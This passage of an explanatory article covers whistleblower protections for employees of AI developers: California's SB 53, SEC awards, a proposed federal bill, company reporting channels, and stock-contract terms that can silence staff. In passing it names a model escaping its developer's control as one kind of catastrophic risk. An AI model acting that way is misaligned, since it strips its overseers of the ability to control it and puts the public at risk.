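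The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The act covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to investigate.

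SB 53 probably would not protect the colleague who discovers the privacy fault, because a leak of personal details is not on that list. An older California law protects employees who report suspected breaches of any law to a government agency or to someone at the company who can investigate. It would cover her if she reasonably believed that the leak broke a privacy law. Neither law is designed for social media posts, so Coxon could not have relied on them for his.

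Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues may become more cautious either way.

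SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employees it covers. An employee first has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

Federal law does more for employees who report that a company has deceived its investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Posner reports that by 2016 it had paid more than $100 million, including one award of over $30 million. If the SEC fined the colleague's employer $50 million for falsely telling investors that it ran a privacy test on every model, she could receive between $5 million and $15 million, enough to make up for all her stock. If the company had released the same model without misleading investors, she would receive nothing.

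The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect employees nationwide who report that AI poses a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee could seek her job back and twice her lost pay, and she could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

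Congress was still considering such proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to strengthen them. The House was moving slowly on AI in general. Its committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

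### Developers' own reporting policies

SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

Some developers had promised protections before the law required them. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, and in October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its most capable models, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also said that no agreement would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or from disclosing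 that they had signed a non-disparagement clause.

Employees will use such a channel only if they trust it. An outside assessor can track people who made reports for two years afterward and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs. If 30% of those who reported problems left and only 15% of their colleagues did, the company would need to explain the difference, though some may have left because the problem they reported alarmed them. The comparison cannot include people who reported anonymously, but a rising share of anonymous reports may mean that staff are becoming more afraid.

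The assessor could also run an anonymous survey asking employees whether they know of a serious fault they have not reported, and roughly how much unvested stock they have. If people with more unvested stock kept quiet more often than colleagues with similar jobs and length of service, that would be better evidence about AI developers than the accounting study offers.

A company can also pay people for useful reports. In the example, a 10% risk of dismissal makes an internal report cost the employee about $120,000 more than silence, so an award somewhat above that would make reporting pay better than silence. The award should be in cash because stock would lose value if the fault became public. The company would have to make sure that nobody earned an award by leaving a fault in a model and reporting it later.

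### Contract terms to check

A director, or an employee with a job offer, can look for these terms in the stock agreement, the exit papers and the rules for share sales:

- The company cannot cancel vested stock, or buy it back cheaply, because of something the holder has said. It can still claw back pay for proven misconduct, as long as the contract says that reporting a danger or criticising the company's safety record is never misconduct.
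- Leaving employees do not have to sign anything to keep stock they have already earned. If the company offers extra money for a promise not to disparage it, the promise leaves out safety concerns and is not itself secret.
- Former employees can sell on the same dates, at the same price and up to the same limits as current staff. If an engineer with $2 million of vested stock values money 10% less for each year she waits, shutting her out of share sales for two years costs her $380,000. At an unlisted company, such access usually depends on the contract.
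- If the company wants to dismiss somebody within a year of her report, a person outside her management line has to approve it first, and her stock keeps vesting during the review. This protects her far more than a shorter cliff would.
- Employees can report to somebody outside the management line who does not own the company's stock. A manager with $10 million of shares would lose $500,000 if the privacy fault became public, so he has his own reason to bury the report. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake and could receive such reports. Other companies could use an outside law firm on a fixed fee, provided that it reports to the directors and not to the executives whose launch is in question.
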